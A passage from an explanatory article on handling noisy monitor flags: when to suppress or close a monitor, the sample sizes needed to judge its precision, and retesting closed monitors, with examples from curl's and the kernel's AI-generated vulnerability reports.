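|---|---|
| Most false flags have one cause that engineers can fix | Switch off the affected check until they have fixed it |
| A few kinds of flag produce most of the noise and prevent little harm | Suppress those kinds and keep the rest |
| The flags are rarely right, but describe serious harm when they are | Send them to specialists with time to check them |
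| Other monitors find the same real cases, including seeded severe ones | Close the source to reviewers |

Live flags alone will rarely be enough to show that a monitor for rare disasters is worthless. In the earlier example, the break-even precision was 1 in 600. To be 95% confident that precision was below break-even, the company would need about 1,800 false flags in a row, which would take 300 hours to check. So it should also run its other monitors on seeded cases of each serious kind, to find out what they would miss if it closed this one.

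### Testing a closed source again

A company can stop sending a monitor's flags to reviewers but keep the monitor running and store the flags, so that it can still find out whether they are right. Curl can't do this with outside reports, because somebody has to read each one to learn whether it is real. Stored flags won't prevent any harm, but keeping them takes few resources.

A team should retest the monitor after any change to its model or definitions, and after any incident that a stored flag had correctly identified. It is also worth retesting when several other companies report that similar monitors have improved, as open-source projects did in spring 2026. The old record is then probably out of date, even if nobody has changed the monitor's instructions.

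The company should also set a date to test the source in case none of these things happens. Once a year is probably not often enough for a source based on AI. The kernel's reports improved within about a month, and curl's improved by the spring after the bounty ended. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reported that a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 found only one low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic's scanner found the "high" one that September, so anyone who had dismissed Anthropic's tools after the May result would have been wrong four months later.

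A small sample can be enough to decide whether to reopen a monitor. Suppose the company closed one when 1% of its flags were right, and now labels a random sample of 50 stored flags, which takes about eight hours. If the company decides in advance to reopen the monitor when at least four of those flags are right, an unchanged monitor has about a 0.2% chance of passing, while one that has improved to 15%, about the rate curl regained, has a 95% chance.
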